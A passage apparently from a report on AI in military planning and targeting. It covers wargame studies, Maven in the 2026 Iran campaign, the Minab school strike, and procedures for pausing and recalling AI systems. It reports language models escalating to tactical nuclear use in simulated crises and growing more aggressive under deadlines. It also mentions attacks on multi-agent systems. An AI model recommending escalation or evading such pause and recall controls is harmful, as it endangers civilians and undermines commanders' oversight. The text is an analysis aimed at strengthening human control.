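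The system then compares the plans by probability of success, expected losses and reliability. If it gives holding the port a 72% chance of success and withdrawing to the river 68%, the four-point difference may be no larger than the variation between runs. The scores can also lead commanders to overlook things that nobody has scored, such as what will happen to the people living in the port. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares this danger with Vietnam, where Robert McNamara's Pentagon relied on counts of enemy dead. Commanders can fix the criteria and their weights before they see any scores, because afterwards they could easily find weights that favour the plan they already like.

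### Escalation in simulated crises

Some researchers have had language models play governments in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model chose to give way, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five older models ran eight fictional countries, and all five escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

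*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise at the US Army War College in which student strategists used Scale AI's Donovan, running on GPT-4o, to plan a response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than the one Donovan first recommended. This was one exercise, and nobody can know which policy would have worked better.

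These results may not predict how models would behave in a real crisis, because a nuclear strike in a game kills nobody and a model may answer as a player or a novelist would. Human players also take risks in games that governments avoid, so the 95% rate is hard to interpret without results from people playing the same game. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The set-up also mattered in Payne's games, where GPT-5.2 tended to hold back in open-ended play but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

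The models in these studies also had a different job from one in a headquarters, which would propose options to a commander and could not launch anything. Its proposals could still influence the decision, because a staff that receives five forceful options and no restrained one may never discuss restraint. Park and colleagues favour simulations in which models play opposing leaders, and see them as evidence that models can reason strategically and assess the risk of escalation. Models may be able to do both, but one that does could still recommend a strike.

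A headquarters can test how a deadline affects its own tool by giving it the same crisis with and without one, repeating both versions enough times to rule out chance. If the deadline alone changes the recommendation from a blockade to an air strike, the commander should know that before using the tool under time pressure. The staff can also require every set of options to include waiting and the least forceful action that might still achieve the purpose.

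### Approval and the order

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning aid for Brazil's armed forces built around human approval. An orchestrator splits an officer's request among specialist agents, each with access to only certain tools and data. The agents return recommendations with a chain of evidence that traces them to their sources. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons before it can proceed.

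Agents' permissions depend on the level of command. In administrative work, agents can collect routine data fairly freely. At the operational level, they can draw on data from the whole theatre and propose courses of action, but only the operational commander can approve one. The design also requires agents to verify who is giving them instructions. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of agents without proper safeguards succeeded up to 100% of the time.

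Park and colleagues propose a system that would supply much of what sits behind such a gate. It takes in the superior's order and live reports. Separate models process images, text and speech, and time-series data, and another step merges their results into the map of the enemy. A wargaming model tests plans against the latest map, and the display shows the phase in which each plan gains or loses its advantage. Neither group reports a working system, so both designs still need testing.

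A single gate at the end comes too late, which is the weakness Annett and Giordano see in final approval of a strike. If an agent dropped the task involving the bridges during mission analysis on Monday, the commander who approves a plan on Thursday cannot see from the plan that a task is missing. Commanders who plan without AI make several smaller decisions along the way, and a headquarters should keep these as separate gates: one for the mission statement, one for the options that go into the wargame, one for the chosen plan and one for the order. This takes perhaps a few hours of the commander's time over several days, and most campaigns leave room for that.

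Braga and colleagues would measure how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its recommendations, counting both as burdens of human oversight. Both measures are lowest when a commander approves everything within seconds, so low values do not always mean that oversight is working well.

AI seems well suited to writing the order once people have made the plan. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a brigade staff whose lead planner explained a defensive operation aloud for 20 minutes, with intelligence and fire support officers adding details. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the order. The lead planner is the best person to check the draft, because correct formatting makes a wrong hour or a missing no-strike area harder to notice. Each limit in the plan should appear in the order with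 the same numbers.

### Whether more options improve decisions

Ohlund and other supporters of these tools treat a larger number of options as a benefit in itself. It helps only as far as somebody can tell the good plans from the bad. Suppose the quality of plans varies in the familiar bell shape. On average, the best of 3 plans is then 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 300 is about 2.9 better. But a staff cannot see true quality. It picks the plan with the highest score, and the expected gain is

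gain = *r* × (advantage of the best of *n*)

where *r* is the correlation between score and true quality, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. If *r* is 0.3, picking the top plan out of 300 gains 0.3 × 2.9 = 0.87, about the same as judging 3 plans perfectly. This assumes that the plans are independent of one another. Plans from one program usually resemble each other, so the real gain from 300 would be smaller still. A headquarters with limited money would often do better to improve its wargames than to generate more plans.

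An early option can also keep planners from considering others. In another Army War College game in July 2025, a team planning for the Pacific turned to Donovan as soon as the rules allowed. Its first plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players discovered this half an hour into the game, and one still objected that "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose, though they describe their evidence as anecdotal. They want planners to think a problem through before consulting the machine. This takes little effort and gives the staff at least one option that did not come from the software.

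The tools may be more useful before the staff starts to narrow its choices. Instructors at the Marine Corps' staff college, writing in War on the Rocks, found language models most valuable for widening the range of ideas early on. In the War College exercise on the cyberattack, however, the students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and it never appeared in the model's responses either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, suggest what nobody has mentioned, but one exercise with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is too little evidence for that. They do not report asking the model what the students had overlooked, which would have been a simple test.

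### Whether planners lose their skill

Critics quoted in Small Wars Journal fear that junior officers who leave the analysis to software will never learn to do it themselves. They add that an AI's well-ordered prose can hide conflicts that a human staff would expose by arguing. In the staff college trial, a group of 14 knew the mission in detail after five hours, and a group of two did after two hours. If the enemy jammed the network on day two, the larger group would have a much better chance of changing the plan by hand.

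The experimenters reply that the tools free officers for harder questions. Defense.info's account of a November 2025 wargame at the same college offers some support, since AI reportedly led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. But officers who do better work with the tool could still do weaker work without it, and none of these trials tested officers months later with the software switched off. The article calls for AI wargames to become the default in the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. If the college does this, it should keep a few groups planning by hand for comparison.

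A headquarters can apply the same idea by running, say, one planning exercise in four without AI. If those plans take longer each time or miss more of the implied tasks, the staff is losing skill. Manual exercises take time from other training, but the staff will have to plan this way whenever the tools fail.

### Centralisation and mission command

AI planning could shift decisions up or down the chain of command. A theatre headquarters that can produce a detailed plan for every brigade in a minute may start sending those plans instead of its intent. But a brigade with the same tool can plan for itself with a small staff and carry on when it loses contact with its superiors.

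Supporters mostly expect smaller staffs to do more. A 2025 Defense One article argues that small teams with AI agents will run several planning groups at once, and three writers in War on the Rocks, two of them Scale AI executives, predict that mission command will change as such staffs act on more information. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that reliance on AI will weaken the trust, shared understanding and initiative on which mission command depends. Their games showed how a tool influenced a team's thinking, but neither the games nor the Air Force experiments compared how much freedom subordinates had with and without such a tool.

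The Air Force work does show one pressure to centralise decisions. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and so has to present those options to a general. Tools that combine air, space and cyber operations in every plan will therefore send more decisions up to whoever commands all three. Unless that general delegates some of the authority in advance, a plan generated in one minute may wait an hour for approval.

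A headquarters that wants to protect mission command can order subordinates to follow its intent and limits, and attach the AI tool's detailed plan as a suggestion they may discard. It can then count how often brigade commanders, who know the ground, change the plan.

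## Supervising AI-assisted targeting

In targeting, the staff chooses the particular buildings, vehicles and people that forces will strike under a plan the commander has approved. American headquarters now do much of this work with AI. In 2026 they did so in a large war, where the results of weak supervision were easier to see than in any exercise.

### The targeting cycle

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps, which a headquarters repeats throughout a campaign. Suppose the headquarters defending the port wants to slow the enemy division by cutting off its fuel, and an analyst finds a warehouse that seems to hold some. The table's last column lists what the Maven Smart System can contribute, based on Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

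| Step | What the staff does | What Maven can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set objectives | The commander decides that the division's fuel matters most this week. | Nothing |
| 2. Develop and rank targets | Analysts establish what the warehouse is, who uses it and what stands next to it, then nominate it. | Combine imagery, radar and intercepted signals; suggest targets, give coordinates and rank them |
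| 3. Match weapons to targets | Planners pick a weapon and estimate the damage to nearby homes. | Suggest munitions and the unit best placed to strike |
| 4. Decide | Lawyers review the file and a commander approves the strike. | Show the options on one screen |
| 5. Carry out the strike | The unit plans its attack and looks at the target again. | Propose an attack route and pass on the order |
| 6. Assess | Analysts judge whether the strike hit the warehouse and slowed the division. | Review damage reports and produce a new target list |

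The second step includes two checks. In vetting, intelligence analysts check whether the information about the warehouse is accurate. In validation, the staff checks whether striking it would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. Validation depends on accurate vetting, because a lawyer whose file describes a fuel store will assess the legality of striking a fuel store, even if the building has since become a clinic. Vetting is optional under American doctrine, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

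The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the American database of possible targets. Every entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The Washington Post's sources describe a long-standing process in which staff nominate an entry, legal advisers review it and, usually, a three-star commander approves it. A separate no-strike list holds protected sites such as hospitals and schools.

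A deliberate target is one that the staff selects in advance from its files. A dynamic target, such as a missile launcher leaving its shelter, appears during operations, so the staff has fresh information but little time to study it. The staff has plenty of time to study a deliberate target, but the file can become outdated. Reviewers therefore normally check deliberate targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

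### Maven and Agent Network

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since turned it into a system that covers most of the targeting cycle. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that a commander could go from identifying a target to ordering a strike by clicking on a screen in a single system.

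Since late 2024, Maven has also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Accounts differ on how much Claude does. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents, while the Washington Post says Maven and Claude together sped up the whole campaign. Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The administration has since barred the company and turned to OpenAI and others, and each new model used in Maven needs new tests.

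Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Current versions are probably better. The figures also measure how well software recognises objects in images, which is a different problem from deciding whether a ten-year-old description of a building is still true.

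The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 to add AI agents that carry out several of these steps in a row. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 described it as a project for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Also in June, Tucker (2026) reported on an agentic tool of this kind in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

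If the fuel warehouse turns out to be empty, for example, an agent could search recent reports for the missing fuel, send a drone to look, find a second warehouse and match a weapon to it before the watch officer has finished reading the damage report. This speed would help most against an enemy that keeps moving its supplies. But the officer would be judging a target on evidence the agent had picked. The Pentagon has published too little about Agent Network to show which of these steps would need a person's permission.

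### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. They had struck 5,500 by 11 March and more than 13,000 after 38 days. A White House count dated 8 April included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

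Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that AI tools could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He said the tools sift data for leaders and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* includes a more specific claim from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations. He said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Both officers were describing their own forces' tools, and neither published measurements. Conley's example is easier to accept as a benefit, because a faster warning protects the crew without shortening anyone's review of a target.

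The first day's 1,000 targets came from files compiled beforehand, not from AI finding them in a day. The United States had been preparing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. Before the attack, the American and Israeli militaries spent what Israel called "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and planners added hundreds more in the last weeks. Maven drew on these files, ranked the targets and supplied coordinates. This sped up every step after the files were compiled, so the campaign depended more than before on the files being accurate.

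It is doubtful that the pace of the strikes won anything lasting. Cooper said that the campaign had met its objectives in less than forty days. However, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. In July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The early strikes on air defences may still have saved aircrews' lives, a benefit that would be overlooked in a verdict on the whole war.

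### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once been part of that base. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected its entry. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*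 (2026), a US official confirms that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the people who developed targets did not know.

Other protections also failed. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that its staff knew the no-strike lists were out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the centre, which stopped its work on updating the lists. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders received database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved strikes, including the one on the school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report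 reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff called parents to come and fetch their children. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there when the missiles hit, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but an Iranian news site and a father waiting at the door put it at 11:20 or later. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, while the Associated Press could not establish how many did. The dead included 26 staff and five parents.

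Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm in wars, spent months identifying the victims from public sources. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the UN mission's total.

| Reported deaths | Who gave the figure, and when |
|---|---|
| About 150, soon raised to 168 | Iranian state media, from 1 March |
| At least 175 | Iranian state media, cited by the Washington Post on 11 March |
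| 157 identified by name, of whom 123 were children; 168 at most | Airwars, cited by the Associated Press on 2 July |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, cited by Cohen in July |
| At least 168 | A UN communication in July, citing information received |
| 157, of whom 123 were children | UN fact-finding mission, cited by EconoTimes on 23 October |
| 156, of whom 120 were children | O'Connor, 26 November |

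Airwars's count is the best documented because it is based on victims' names. It is a minimum, since researchers had no access to the site and the blast left many bodies unrecognisable.

Less is known about AI's role. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg's sources said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. None of the reports describes software ordering or launching the strike.

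The Pentagon's investigation found early on that the United States was responsible, according to press reports of 11 March. The officer in charge submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. A US official told Cohen that the delay since then was because failures going back years needed more examination. The Senate's draft defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings, Amnesty International USA reports. Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, the findings were still unpublished. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

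### Human error, or a process too fast for its checks

Albergotti's sources, mostly former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame only human error. Analysts missed changes in satellite images, and someone failed to enter public information about the school in the database. The New York Times quoted officials who also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. On this account, Maven passed on a mistake made before it was linked to Claude, and a staff working with paper maps would have hit the same building. American planners made a similar mistake without any AI in 1999, when they struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Software might even have prevented the Minab strike by finding the school in Iranian business listings, where Reuters found it.

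Defense One concludes the opposite, that Maven moves targets through the process faster than people can validate them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that, although AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies what militaries already do.

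The human-error account is convincing about where the mistake came from, but less so about why it wasn't corrected. Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If Cohen's later report is right, commanders did have a reason, but they bypassed the warnings out of haste, which supports the view that the campaign moved too fast for its checks.

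It is also hard to blame Maven's speed, because the school was a fixed building on an old list, in a war that planners had been preparing for weeks, and nobody had to judge it in seconds. One of the Washington Post's sources thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for the files. They probably lacked people more than time. Maven matters here because it lets a small staff put a thousand targets before a commander without anyone having to notice that the staff is too small to check them.

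Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. The unpublished report could resolve much of the uncertainty by showing whether anyone opened the school's file in the 48 hours before the strike, and what they saw.

### Gospel and Lavender

Well before the Iran campaign, Israel was using Gospel to propose buildings as targets in Gaza and Lavender to mark suspected militants there. In 2023, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that AI had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas staff had previously found about 50 a year. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

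The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although a sample check had found that about 10% of the markings were wrong. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats both figures. It also quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, who infers that Israel was almost certainly using the same or a similar system in Iran. The Washington Post reports that the Israeli military also uses Maven.

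The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The military was describing its rules and the officers were describing practice, so both accounts could be partly true. No outside investigator has had access to the records that would show how long the checks took.

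If the officers are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, and an error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Experiments with Israeli personnel have found no automation bias, but a reviewer without that bias could still miss an error with only 20 seconds to check each name.

Lavender's output is also harder to check than the Minab file was. A recent photograph can show that a building has a playground, but checking whether a man belongs to an armed group requires separate intelligence about him. If the program has already used all the available intelligence, the analyst has nothing to check its output against.

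### How many analysts a campaign needs

Suppose a proper check of one file takes an analyst 30 minutes, enough to compare a recent image with an older one and search public maps for signs of civilian use. A thousand checks would then take about 63 analysts, each working an eight-hour shift. The 20 people who could run a US Army corps's targeting with Maven would manage 320 checks a day if they did nothing else. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, with about three times that many on the first day.

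A headquarters that chooses when a war starts can spread out the work of checking files beforehand. Nine analysts could check the first day's 1,000 files in a week. But a check loses value as it ages, and doing them all in the last 48 hours would take 32 analysts on each of the two days. If only ten analysts do all the checks in the last shift, they have less than five minutes for each file.

Some mistakes get through even a proper check. If 1% of 13,000 entries are out of date and review catches 80% of those 130, the other 26 strikes go ahead. Some would hit empty sheds, and one might hit a school. The 1% is an assumption and may be too low, since the Los Angeles Times found that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

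The next table varies the review and keeps the 130 outdated entries. The catch rates are also assumptions.

| Kind of review | Share caught | Outdated entries struck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 130 |
| One analyst, five minutes | 40% | 78 |
| One analyst, 30 minutes | 80% | 26 |
| Two analysts, 30 minutes each, same sources | 80% | 26 |
| Two analysts, 30 minutes each, independent sources | 96% | About 5 |

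The example assumes that the first analyst missed 26 errors because the sources showed no sign of them, so a second analyst using the same sources would not catch them either. In practice, the second analyst would catch a few that the first overlooked through tiredness. With independent sources, the second analyst catches 80% of the remaining 26. Adding a second analyst doubles the work to 1,000 analyst-hours per thousand targets.

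Twenty-six wrong strikes out of 13,000 is an error rate of 0.2%. A commander who saw only that percentage would probably think the process was excellent, so the staff should also report the expected number of wrong strikes.

### Expiry dates, second reviews and a slower campaign

An expiry date on target data would have applied to the Minab file. Commanders went ahead despite warnings, so another warning when the date passes would not be enough. The software should remove the entry from the list of targets a commander can approve, and restore it only when an analyst attaches newer evidence. The expiry period should run from the date of the latest evidence. If it restarted whenever somebody opened the file, the reviews after 2019 would have kept the school on the list.

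How often an entry needs review depends on the target. A radar on a mountain top might need a new look once a year, and a building on a town street every 30 days. When a war starts suddenly, thousands of entries may have expired, and a commander may have good reason to strike some of those targets anyway. A named senior officer could be allowed to override the expiry date one entry at a time and record the reason, so that no single decision could clear hundreds. A hurried analyst can still defeat the expiry rule by attaching a new image without studying it. At the Minab site, for example, a recent picture shows a building in a compound, and an analyst would see the significance of the wall only by comparing that picture with one from before 2015.

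A second review catches the most errors when the reviewer works from different sources, does not see the first analyst's conclusion, and looks for evidence that the site is civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes recent American practice in similar terms, with several intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings of targets. Restoring those teams would cost far less than the missiles. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

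Targeting experts suggested one such feature to the Los Angeles Times: an automatic comparison of every target with public maps and business listings. If the program flagged 5% of 13,000 entries, analysts would have 650 files to examine closely. At 30 minutes each, this would take 325 hours, a little more than one analyst's work over 38 days. A match should send the file to a person but not cancel the strike, because an enemy can label a barracks as a school on a public map. Analysts should give little weight to the absence of a match, since many clinics and shelters aren't on any map. The headquarters also needs one place where any analyst can report a doubt and have it attached to the target's file. The analyst in 2019 had no such place to report to.

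If these checks take more hours than the staff has, the headquarters has to add analysts or strike fewer targets. A commander can write the limit into the daily order. For example, if forty analysts can each check 16 targets in a shift, the headquarters approves no more than 640 targets that day. The number of analysts then limits the campaign just as the number of aircraft or missiles does, and a commander who wants to go faster has to ask for more analysts.

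The strongest military argument against such a cap is that surprise on the first day lasts only a few hours, and a launcher that survives them may kill people in the attacker's own cities. But that argument applies much better to launchers, radars and aircraft than to buildings. The White House's count for Iran included 1,450 industrial targets, and a factory will usually still be there a week later. A headquarters could spend its first hours of review on targets that can shoot or move, and hold back fixed sites near homes until somebody has reviewed them again. In Iran, the designated targets had mostly run out by July and the war went on, which suggests that striking the last few thousand more slowly would have done the campaign little harm. Nobody can be sure of that, since a slower campaign would also have given Iran time to move equipment and repair damage.

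Assessment, the sixth step of the cycle, lets a staff find out whether its checks work. Lewis considers this more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision. The US military assesses damage in three stages, and the first two had indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school. In the third, DIA analysts normally study all the relevant intelligence, but Cohen's sources said that stage had not begun by early July. An official replied that the independent investigation had replaced it. The sources also said that CENTCOM had restricted what the investigators learned to a handful of officers while other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. Those commanders needed to know at least which other targets on their lists carried the same warning.

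## Stopping, recalling and replacing a system

A commander who loses confidence in an AI system, or whose government agrees to a ceasefire, has to regain control of a system that is already running. The commander may veto one decision, pause a function, recall deployed systems or withdraw a system from the campaign. Each of these actions needs its own order and its own list of people who may give it, because a watch officer who hears only "stop the drones" has to guess which one the commander wants. The allocation of authority below is a suggestion, and the times are approximate.

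| Action | Example | Who may order it | Time it takes | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto one decision | Call off one strike on the coastal road | The operator, or anyone involved who doubts the target | Seconds | A busy operator, or a munition too close to turn away |
| Pause a function | Stop the convoy agent from changing routes | The watch officer or the agent's owner | Minutes | A second copy still running, or orders the agent has already sent |
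| Recall deployed systems | Bring 40 patrol boats back to port | The commander or a superior | Minutes to send, hours to complete | Jamming, low fuel, or a munition that cannot land |
| Withdraw a system from the campaign | Remove a language model from every directorate | The commander for one headquarters, the defence ministry for the whole force | Weeks or months | No tested replacement |

Pausing software does not cancel the orders it has already issued. If the convoy agent has sent twelve lorries towards a bridge that engineers now think is unsafe, the lorries keep driving after the agent stops. The watch officer needs a list of every order the agent issued in the past few hours, and somebody has to radio the drivers. The pause itself should cut off the agent's access to its tools and databases. Typing "stop" to a language model is less reliable and does not stop copies that other directorates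 are running.

### A ceasefire with 400 systems

Suppose two governments agree at noon that fighting will end at 18:00. The headquarters has 400 armed drones and boats deployed, and 5% of them miss any one recall message. If the misses are independent, the number that miss all of *k* messages is on average

400 × 0.05ᵏ

The first message fails to reach 20 systems. About 1 system misses both of the first two messages, and an average of 0.05 miss all three. Three messages sent ten minutes apart would therefore seem to be enough.

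When the enemy jams the signal, misses are no longer independent. Suppose 20 of the 400 systems are in a valley where the enemy jams every frequency they use, and the other 380 receive everything. The miss rate for a single message is still 5%, but 20 systems remain active whether the message is sent three times or thirty. Sending the message by a different route, such as a relay aircraft above the valley, would help more than repeating it.

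The headquarters also cannot tell exactly which systems did not get the message. If 5% of acknowledgements are lost on the way back, 19 of the 380 systems that received the first message will appear silent. With the 20 that did not receive it, the staff sees 39 silent systems, about half of which have already stopped. Some may also have crashed.

People have missed ceasefire orders too. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop fighting. On 7 May the submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships off the Scottish coast, apparently because its crew had not received the order.

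A drone that has lost contact cannot receive an order to stop, so its permission to attack should expire automatically. Suppose a ceasefire begins at 18:00 and headquarters stops renewing permissions at 14:00. If each permission lasts four hours, even a drone that receives no messages all afternoon will stop attacking by 18:00. If permissions last eight hours, a drone that received its last renewal just before noon could still attack almost two hours into the ceasefire. A permission should therefore last no longer than the shortest notice of a ceasefire that the commander expects to get. The drone also has to measure the time with its own clock, because an enemy who can fake satellite signals may be able to shift a clock that depends on them.

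Short permissions let an enemy disarm a drone by jamming it for four hours, and the lost-contact rule in an order may disarm it much sooner. The commander might accept that risk for munitions that hunt vehicles on a road with refugees, but give a ship's missile defences a much longer permission. Those defences would normally stay on during a ceasefire anyway, restricted to firing at incoming weapons.

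After expiry ends the attacks, the systems still have to return. A boat 60 nautical miles out needs three hours to return at 20 knots. Munitions that cannot land have to ditch somewhere that both sides can avoid or clear. Air-defence crews need the return routes and times so that they do not shoot down friendly aircraft, as a Patriot battery did in 2003 when it hit a Tornado returning to base. The headquarters should also tell the other side how many systems it cannot account for and where they last reported. This gives away some military information, but an unexplained attack an hour into the ceasefire could restart the war.

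### Noticing corrupted data

Staff usually notice a jammed link quickly because the map stops moving, but corrupted data are harder to notice because the system keeps running. In December 2001, an American air controller near Kandahar changed the battery in a satellite-navigation device while directing a strike. When the device came back on, it displayed its own position instead of the target's. The coordinates were in the correct format, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

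A weekly comparison between an agent and a frozen copy would not catch an error like this, because both would read the same false input. To catch it, the staff needs a source outside the feed. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch after a training scenario got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

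A headquarters can make similar checks every day. Its lorry drivers know where they are, so if the map shows a lorry three kilometres from its driver's reported position, the navigation data for that area are suspect. If a depot's fuel figure has not changed for twelve hours although three convoys have left, the feed has probably failed. Such checks are better at finding faults than deception, because an enemy who gets into a database can change a few entries and leave the totals looking normal. The best protection then is a person who has seen the place the data describe.

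After finding a bad data feed, the staff has to establish when it went bad. If the fault began at 02:00 on Tuesday and the staff notices it at 10:00 on Thursday, 56 hours of forecasts, routes and target files may depend on false data. The agent's owner pauses the functions that used the feed, and the staff reviews their outputs, starting with strikes that have not yet happened. The agent's memory may also contain the false data. Restoring a copy saved just before the fault began removes the false data, but it also removes 56 hours of good reports, which the staff has to check and enter again.

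### Working without the system

While a function is paused, somebody has to do its work, and that person first needs a way to communicate. American forces rank their communication options in a PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). A plan can look safer than it is if its options share equipment. A headquarters with two satellite links through the same ground terminal will lose both if a missile hits the terminal. Early in the 2026 war, Iran struck two satellite terminals at the American naval base in Bahrain.

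DefenseScoop's *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* (2026) describes how the US Army prepared for such attacks by copying part of its Middle East network to Europe. It did so because of attacks on networks during the 12-Day War of 2025. NETCOM, the command that runs the Army's networks, first identified the sites whose loss would do the most harm, including the data centre that supplied most network and security services. It then held exercises to decide which sites elsewhere could take over the satellite links. The transfer covered cloud services, bandwidth and the right to change network settings. Because each theatre had built its network differently, engineers had to replicate the Middle Eastern design in Europe. Specialists moved from the Middle East to Europe to run it.

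Major General Jacqueline McPhail, who commands NETCOM, said her greatest concern had been taking capacity away from Europe. A spokesperson would not say whether the Army used the copy during the war, so its performance under attack is unknown. To move an AI agent this way, a headquarters also has to copy its memory, permissions and data feeds. Troops in the Gulf would still depend on a long link to Europe and would need a way to work when it failed.

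Manual procedures are much slower than most staffs now expect. If manual work is no faster than it was in 2003, the 20 people who can run a US Army corps's targeting with Maven could do only about 1% of that work by hand. Much of a fallback plan is therefore a list of what the headquarters will stop doing. The headquarters might continue missile defence and fuel deliveries, but strike only targets that analysts had checked before the failure. Printing unit positions, current orders and protected sites every six hours gives the staff a recent record to work from, although the printouts need guarding like any other secret document.

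The staff must know these procedures before it needs them. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping it, partly because an enemy can interfere with satellites. Organisers of a headquarters exercise should switch the AI tools off halfway through, without warning. A staff that works on paper from the start never practises the changeover, when orders are most likely to get lost. The organisers can time how long the staff takes to issue its first correct order. They should then switch the tools back on, which is also risky because the software's picture will be hours old, and an agent that resumes work before anyone has entered the decisions the staff made in the meantime may reverse them.

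### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

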